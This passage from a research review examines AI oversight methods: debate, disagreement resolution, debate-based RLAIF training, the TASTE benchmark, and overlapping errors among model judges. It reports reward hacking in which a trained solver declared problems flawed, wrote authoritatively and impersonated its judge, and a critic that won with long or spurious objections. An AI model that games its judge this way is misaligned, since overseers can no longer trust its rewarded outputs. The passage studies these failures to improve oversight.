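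Carro and colleagues tried to even this out by instructing AI judges to hold a true or a false belief about each topic. This lowered their initial accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro to 60.1% and GPT-4o to 60.9%, slightly above the people's final score, but left Claude Sonnet 4 at about 51%. These figures are hard to interpret because a model that sticks to a false belief after a good argument may be unable to follow the argument, or may just be following its instructions.

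### Advisers who try to agree

Jiang and colleagues tested an alternative to debate, called disagreement resolution, in which the models try to reach agreement. They took 620 very hard questions on which two strong models gave different answers, and scored the cases where one of the two was right. In their version of debate, each model has to defend its original answer for up to five turns. In disagreement resolution, the models look for the crux, the premise or step they disagree on, and either may adopt the other's answer after each exchange. A much weaker model, GPT-4o-mini or Gemma-3-4B, reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

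The table gives the average accuracy for two pairs of advisers. "Separate advice" means the judge read arguments that the two models wrote without seeing each other's.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Separate advice | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
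| Better adviser alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 points overall, but debate did no better than chance. Exactly one of the two advisers was right on each scored question, so a judge who tossed a coin between their answers would have scored 50%. Debate also did worse than letting the judge read two separate arguments. Disagreement resolution did slightly worse than always accepting the better adviser's answer, although an overseer might not know in advance which adviser is better.

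The judge, GPT-4o-mini, had almost no influence on the result. The advisers agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted their agreed answer 605 times out of 607. The method is therefore a multi-agent discussion with a final approval step, and the 62.1% figure mainly measures how often two models persuade each other of the right answer.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers follow instructions and reason reliably, and accept that neither method protects against a dishonest model. This is a serious restriction for oversight, because the judge is there in case the models can't be trusted. If both advisers settle on the same wrong answer, which the paper calls an agreement trap, this judge will almost certainly approve it. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but trailed it by about 3 for stronger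 ones, which could apparently learn something from the arguments.

### Training against a judge that makes mistakes

All of these experiments used debate to help a judge answer questions. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models. Training is harder for the judge because the model gets thousands of chances to produce answers that the judge wrongly accepts. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a judge model's verdicts serve as rewards. Reward hacking occurs when the trained model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its reward rises while its work gets worse.

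Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, served as the judge and was not trained. In ordinary RLAIF, the model wrote a solution, and its reward was the share of eight judge votes that accepted the solution. In debate, the same model also played a critic that argued against the solution before the judge voted. If the solver's reward was 0.75, the critic's was 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

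Under ordinary RLAIF, accuracy on problems outside the training set peaked at 72.6% and then fell, even as the rewards kept growing. With debate, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that model and ordinary RLAIF's peak. The stability matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer without correct answers can't see when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop training.

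The model trained without a critic found crude tricks. It declared problems flawed, used authoritative language, and inserted comments that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, it was impersonating the judge about 90% of the time. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The model trained with a critic still took mathematical shortcuts but did not develop the same tricks.

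The critic can hack the judge too. In preliminary runs with no length limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but also prevented the critic from explaining a subtle error properly. Kenton and colleagues think training with debate will lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players in a similar way. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

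A further experiment suggests that the judge was the bottleneck. The researchers trained the critic with two different rewards, both based on the correct answers. The critic learned to say accurately whether a solution was right, but it improved only slowly when it had to persuade the frozen judge to reach the right verdict. Irving and colleagues' hope that lies are harder to tell than to refute depends on a judge who can recognise a good refutation.

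This is the best evidence so far that debate can improve training, and it fits the theory well. The answer to a mathematics problem follows from the problem, so the judge had all the facts it needed. On its own, the judge solved only 66.7% of the test problems, but training on its verdicts produced a model that solved 74.7%. Ordinary RLAIF also produced a model that outperformed its judge, so debate accounts for only the last two percentage points of the gain and for the stability. The experiment didn't test what happens when the critic has to cite a fact that the judge can't derive.

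### More reasoning for the judge

If a judge fails because it hasn't worked through the steps, giving it more computation should help. Kenton and colleagues tested the reverse by switching off their judge's reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The trained model learned to fool this judge sooner. Letting the solver answer the critic then restored accuracy almost to the level the normal judge had reached with a single criticism. The extra turn had made no difference with the normal judge. The debaters' computation can therefore replace some of the judge's own, at least in mathematics.

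Judging research proposals is much less like checking a calculation. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher felt strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores favored the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time.

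The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and no other model did clearly better than chance. The researchers also varied how much the models reasoned, in the normal format and in a harder one where a model scores each proposal without seeing the other:

| Fable 5's reasoning effort | Choosing between two proposals | Scoring one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 48% | 46% |
| Maximum | 60% | 58% |

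Of the models compared this way, only Fable 5 improved with more effort in both formats. Baig and colleagues estimate that each model's score could be off by about ten points either way, so some of this rise could be luck. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol stayed near chance even at maximum effort, so more reasoning isn't enough in general.

Fable 5 made mistakes more often when both proposals in a pair answered the same prompt. Each prompt described a research problem, and the instructions told both people and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered it. The models focused on this anyway. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts. To average 60% overall, it must have scored only about 25% on the 18 pairs that shared a prompt, where guessing would score 50%. A score that far below chance means Fable 5 was applying a different standard from the researchers'.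 When Baig and colleagues removed the prompt, models improved by 17 points on the pairs that had shared one.

If a judge applies the wrong standard, thinking longer can make its verdicts more consistent without making them more accurate. Taking a majority vote among judges who share a mistake can have the same effect.

### Second opinions from similar models

An overseer can also use computation to run a second reviewer. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 20% of the errors in a set of reports. If they miss errors independently, only 4% of the errors will get past both. If the second misses 60% of the errors that got past the first, 12% will get past both, and a third reviewer of the same kind may add very little.

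Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. More capable models tended to make more similar mistakes. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them. When a stronger model trained on a weaker one's labels, it gained more if their knowledge differed. This overlap is a problem both for checking a model's work and for training on the verdicts.

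Carro and colleagues' panels of AI judges show the same weakness on a small scale. When seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate they had read, their accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be chance. Panels of seven drawn from five different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of three copies, judges in the minority gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one (25.8% against 17.7%), while in mixed panels they gave up wrong answers more often.

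The mixed panels also included stronger models and used instructions with varied personas, so the judges' different mistakes may not fully explain the result. But simply enlarging a panel from three judges to seven made no significant difference to final accuracy with any method of combining their views.

Running more copies of a model adds computation, but consulting a different model may add knowledge that the first one lacks. Models from different companies still learn from much of the same text, so they can all miss a mistake that is common in it. An overseer who suspects such a mistake needs a document, a measurement or a person with different experience.

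### Doing research and judging it

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on *TASTE*, even though Baig and colleagues point out that both are at the frontier on general tests of AI agents. This may be because agents often have something to measure. Tests of AI systems' research skills, for example, often use tasks with automatic scores or detailed rubrics.

Some safety research has a measurable target too. For example, AI agents looking for ways to make a small model less deceptive can try a method, see whether the model deceives less often, and drop the method if it doesn't. The result is external information, because even a model that has read every paper may be unable to predict it. A model taking *TASTE* can't run experiments and has to predict which proposal the researchers will prefer.

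An agent can succeed without good judgement if it can measure how well each idea works. If only 5% of its ideas are better than the best human one, fifty independent attempts have a 92% chance of including at least one that is, and the agent can find it by comparing scores. Such an agent could do badly on *TASTE* and still find a better method than the researchers do.

The low scores on *TASTE* may have other causes. The test measures agreement with researchers' preferences, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which would have worked. The researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals. Baig and colleagues attribute 23% of the disagreements to different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalize, and 21% to different views of a proposal's importance, practicality and novelty. Experiments could settle many of the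 disagreements about expectations. For those about importance, practicality and novelty, a model would need information about what these particular researchers value, which it can't derive from the proposals.

The models may also have had too little to work with. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubts that the test provided enough resources "for either to give a considered opinion". Some human disagreements came from misreading a proposal or not knowing about earlier work, which a search tool could help a model find. The subject also matters, because an agent can provoke and count deception in a small model today, while much safety research concerns how future systems might behave.

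An agent given a score to improve may raise it without achieving what people care about, a risk that *TASTE* avoids. For example, an agent that improves a model's score on a test of deception may have made the model more honest, or may have only taught it to pass that test. The solver that impersonated its judge also did very well by the only measure it had. Someone has to judge whether the measure still tracks what people care about, which is closer to what *TASTE* tests.

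An experiment could separate the explanations by carrying out both proposals in each of many pairs and recording which had the better measured result. Models and researchers would predict the results in advance, and some of the models could first run a small pilot of each proposal. If models without pilots predicted as well as the researchers, their poor scores on *TASTE* would probably reflect a difference in values. If only the models with pilots did well, their success would come more from the pilot measurements than from their judgement.
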